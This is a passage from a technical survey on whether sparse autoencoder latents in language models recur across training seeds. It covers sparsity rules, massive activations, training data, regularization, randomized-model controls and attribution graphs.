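Song and colleagues reported a more encouraging result, an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent fired. Latents that fired at most about twice per million tokens averaged 0.51, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. They also asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely the labels of matched latents agreed in meaning. Pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 scored 4.1 on average and pairs above 0.58 scored 8.3, which gives some support to a cut-off near 0.7.

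Researchers can estimate how reliably each latent recurs by training SAEs with many seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it recurred in no more than 5 percent. The average latent recurred in about 75 percent of runs, and about half the latents were stable and about a tenth unstable.

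### When only the sparsity rule changes

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared sparsity rules on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same dictionary size. The table shows the runs with about 60 active latents per token.

| Rule | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
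| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 SAEs were the most consistent but reconstructed the activations worst. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain their consistency. An L1 SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86 percent of the variance, but 0.6 percent of the L1 latents were unstable, compared with 5.3 percent of the TopK latents. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1 more consistent than TopK on GPT-2 at similar sparsity.

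Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent. They chose the settings that made each rule's runs agree best, so the rules were not compared at equal sparsity. Their L1 SAEs also had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the settings and the model, although the GPT-2 results are the fairer test at a fixed L0.

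These studies measure how consistent each rule's inventory is across runs. A rule could give consistent inventories that still differ from those of every other rule. To measure that difference, one would match TopK latents with L1 latents at the same L0, then compare the shared fraction with the fractions for two TopK runs and two L1 runs. If the fraction between rules were much lower than both, changing the rule would alter the inventory more than changing the seed does. Naihin and Stambler's comparison of ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs comes close to this test, but their figure of 13.4 percent needs to be compared with the fractions for pairs of runs that use the same rule.

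### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

A latent can fail to recur even though both runs represent the same part of the activations. Suppose one run learns four perpendicular directions, d₁ to d₄, and another run learns these mixtures of them:

½(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

½(d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄)

½(d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄)

½(d₁ − d₂ − d₃ + d₄)

The mixtures also have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and span the same four-dimensional space. But each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction from the first run, so with a cut-off of 0.7, no directions match between the two runs.

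Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They took the decoder directions of one run's unstable latents and calculated the main dimensions they occupy. These dimensions described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as the original ones. In a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

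However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large. The unstable latents effectively occupied 59 to 65 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. Knowing the subspace therefore still leaves many possible directions for the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues present this mixing as one way unstable latents can arise, without claiming that it explains all of them.

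Unstable latents also had less effect on the model. They fired about 40 percent as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the unstable latents' labels and 11 percent of the stable ones', while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable latents' labels and 32 percent of the stable ones'. On this evidence, a new seed mostly changes how an SAE divides up spelling and punctuation, and affects broader concepts less.

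### Massive activations

The latents with the largest effect on a model can be less likely than others to recur with a new seed. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 latents recurred with a new seed, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents.

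They traced this to massive activations, a few entries of the activation vector that become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. In those five models, the resulting direction accounts for at least 93 percent of the variance in the layer they studied. An SAE can represent that direction with one latent or with several whose components in other directions cancel.

Suppose the direction is v, w is perpendicular to it, and an input has strength 6 along v. A latent that points along v can reconstruct this with an activation of 6. Two latents with directions 0.5v + 0.87w and 0.5v − 0.87w can do the same with activations of 6 each, because the parts along w cancel. Both solutions have zero error, and TopK allows either one if its limit on active latents leaves room. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its activation is 6 while the pair's activations add up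 to 12.

The example also shows why setting a latent to zero can be a misleading test of its importance. Zeroing one of the two latents removes half of v from the reconstruction and also adds an error of 5.2 along w that the two latents had previously canceled. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that was perpendicular to v, and this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent. Most of these latents' apparent importance therefore came from an error that the removal introduced.

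To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing SAE, ranking only the latents that don't overlap with the direction worked about as well. Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary consistent, since only 44 to 68 percent of all latents recurred even with the direction removed.

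The next table shows how the sparsity rule affects the problem. Each figure is the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recurred.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |

In another experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training. The share of features that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1 percent. This is strong evidence that the sparsity rule can determine whether runs find the same features, even when the usual measures of quality barely change.

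With the penalty, however, the runs consistently spread the dominant direction across many latents instead of reaching the tidy solution in the example. The number of latents that partly overlapped with the direction rose from 65 to 1,307 per run, and the share of them that recurred across runs rose from 3 to 72 percent. This consistency doesn't show that GPT-2 itself divides the direction that way.

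Massive activations also distort the usual measure of accuracy. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

### More data

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs by comparing smaller runs on Gemma 2 2B with a run on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the larger run's level early. Most other benchmark scores didn't improve steadily with more data, but the match between latents did.

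| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | L1, same partner | L1, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately long before its directions settle. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights, because two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs. If so, some latents may have matched only because they started with the same weights, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

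Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens of activations from GPT-2. As the number of tokens grew, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off at about 8 percent. More training therefore makes more latents recur across seeds, but it probably won't make all of them recur.

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps explain that limit. A small run and a large run converge on the same latents as both get more data, but only if training finds the best solution and the loss has just one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If two dictionaries are equally good, more data makes the estimates of their losses more precise but doesn't favor either one.

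The choice of training activations also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of at random, latent labels scored higher in 79 percent of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. The selected vectors were also longer than average, by 29 percent in the smallest sample from Gemma. This method changes how common each kind of input is in the training data, so it could change which features the SAE learns.

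### Training for consistency

Some methods make runs agree more by adding a term to the ordinary loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. With decoder directions fixed at length 1, the penalty affects only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, it raised the fraction of live latents shared across runs of TopK SAEs from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

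It also eliminated about 90 percent of the latents. With 40 active latents per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage shared, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Comparing it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents would test this, but they leave that to future work.

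The same caution applies to steering. Jedryszek and Crook added each sampled latent's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the output moved toward the latent's label. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13 percent, but the 13 percent figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid label. Counting those 115 as failures lowers the rate to 8 percent.

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs to a strict order over all latents, which improved consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Group Bias Adaptation, which limits how often each latent fires, also made its top-ranked latents more consistent than TopK's. Mutual Feature Regularization trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar latents, so agreement between those SAEs isn't independent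 evidence.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected latents from several independent runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Some latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions can still help reconstruction. Because the method drops less reproducible latents, it is better for finding concepts that recur across seeds than for making a complete list.

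### What agreement and disagreement show

When SAEs trained from different seeds disagree, the random start has affected the results, but either inventory may still be correct. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data from 80 known features. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as features, each run could match the true features well and still differ from the others in its remaining latents.

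Runs with different seeds can agree because they all share the same error. In the earlier example, where concepts p and q always occurred together, an L1 penalty would favor the wrong directions p′ and q′ whatever the seed. Setting L0 too low can likewise push every run toward the same mixed latents.

Separate training runs can also miss the same features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on synthetic data in which a few features were common and most were rare. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent. All four found mainly the most common features. The absence of a latent for a rare concept from several SAEs is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

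Agreement between runs is more informative when the runs are less alike. A latent that appears under both TopK and L1, in dictionaries of different sizes and on different text, is less likely to be a product of one sparsity rule. But all these SAEs reconstruct each activation from a small number of fixed directions. If the model represents a concept as a curve, they could all divide the curve into similar pieces.

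### Untrained language models

Comparing SAEs trained on a language model with SAEs trained on a randomized copy tests whether an inventory reflects anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They randomized every weight in some copies and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, in others.

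Label scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, especially at larger model sizes. Scores fell to about chance in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it appeared.

The control points to a likely explanation. In a random model, a word such as "often" still has the same embedding each time, so a latent can fire on it reliably although the model has learned nothing about adverbs. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a single random layer. If the inputs are x = Dz, where D contains the concepts' directions and z their sparse strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

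Wx = (WD)z

A random network can change the directions that represent concepts in its input without changing their strengths, so an SAE trained on the output could find the same concepts as one trained on the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

A high label score therefore shows that the label predicts when a latent fires, but not that the language model learned or uses the concept. The results also don't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. They also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, and found a difference that the average label score didn't reflect. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed specific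 to one or a few tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison using seed consistency instead of label scores. Many latents were stable across seeds in SAEs trained on the trained GPT-2, but very few were in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. This held over a wide range of cut-offs for stability. SAEs on the random model could still get high label scores, so consistency distinguished the two models where label scores might not have. The text and the architecture alone can't explain the stable latents in the trained model.

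The test used only GPT-2, a small model, whereas Heap and colleagues found that labels were least useful for distinguishing trained from random models when the models were large. The low consistency between runs on the random model is also somewhat surprising, because a random model preserves the identity of each token, which every run could in principle recover. The low consistency may partly reflect how hard the random model's activations are for an SAE to learn.

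*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such comparisons into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis hadn't corrected for chance. A researcher would apply the same interpretability method to the real model and to many randomized ones, then count how often a randomized model's explanation fits at least as well as the real model's. If 2 of 99 randomized models met that standard, for example, the p-value would be 0.03. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing one block tests only what that block contributes.

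The opposite control keeps the SAE fixed and changes the model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits and compared each latent's activations on the same tokens before and after. The correlation between the two sets of activations was below 0.9 for 19 percent of the active latents, even though the model's next-token predictions improved slightly. SAE training can't have caused these changes, because the SAE stayed the same, but the changes it can reveal still depend on the directions it learned to detect.

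### Random directions in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version for Gemma 2 2B, they froze the decoder directions at random values and trained only the other parameters. In another, they trained the directions too but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

When the decoder could move only a limited amount during training, BatchTopK latents had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. They did at least as well as the ordinary SAE on RAVEL, which tests editing one attribute at a time. The SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE's accuracy of 0.70 at classifying text with a single latent, but it scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE.

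The version with limited movement still leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with something it learned, far more than two unrelated directions would have in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The frozen decoder is the stricter test. Its lower RAVEL scores suggest that learned directions matter for editing the model, but they are still high enough to show that a latent can be useful without being the only suitable one. Two SAEs with decoders frozen at different random directions would share no latents by the usual cut-off, yet both could do fairly well.

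This limits what steering can establish. In the example with p and q, adding p′ to the activations moves them 0.89 as far along p as adding p itself would, and also 0.45 along q. If the output then contains more of concept p, the experiment confirms that p′ affects the output. It doesn't show that the model uses p′ as a unit, because adding p or many of the directions between p and p′ would have a similar effect.

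### Effects on circuit graphs

Researchers also use inventories to build attribution graphs, which trace how latents in one layer affect latents in the next. Each link is the rate at which a later latent's score changes with an earlier latent's activation. The graph usually includes only the latents that were active on the input, so it can't show which others would become active if the input changed.

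*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that, across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. If the TopK cut-off is 2, raising a latent's score from 1.98 to 2.02 raises its activation from 0 to 2.02. In an SAE whose threshold is zero, the same change in score can change the activation by at most 0.04.

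The sparsity rule therefore affects how accurately the graph predicts changes. On the same layers of the same model, the graph's median error was 0.79 for a TopK pair and 0.08 for an L1 pair, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The pairs came from different releases and may differ in more than the rule, but the jumps at the cut-off explain most of the gap.

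Applying the TopK rule again after predicting the new scores reduced the error in the predicted latents from 0.74 to 0.12 on one pair. But it raised the average error in predicting the model's output on a grammar task from 0.15 to 0.29. The jumps between latents were larger than the change in the model's own activations, and the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct canceled the excess.

The same paper compares graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds. Pairing latents one-to-one recovered only 22 percent of a graph's squared size, while describing each latent as a combination of several latents from the other run recovered 57 percent. This difference fits the finding that runs often divide the same subspace differently.

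The cut-off accounts for another part of the disagreement. For the latents active in one run, combinations of the other run's latents recovered 85 percent of the graph if they could include inactive latents, and 47 percent if they couldn't. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73 percent of the difference, compared with 11 percent for a random tenth. Two circuit diagrams can therefore show different latents for the same computation when a latent falls just above the cut-off in one run and just below it in the other.
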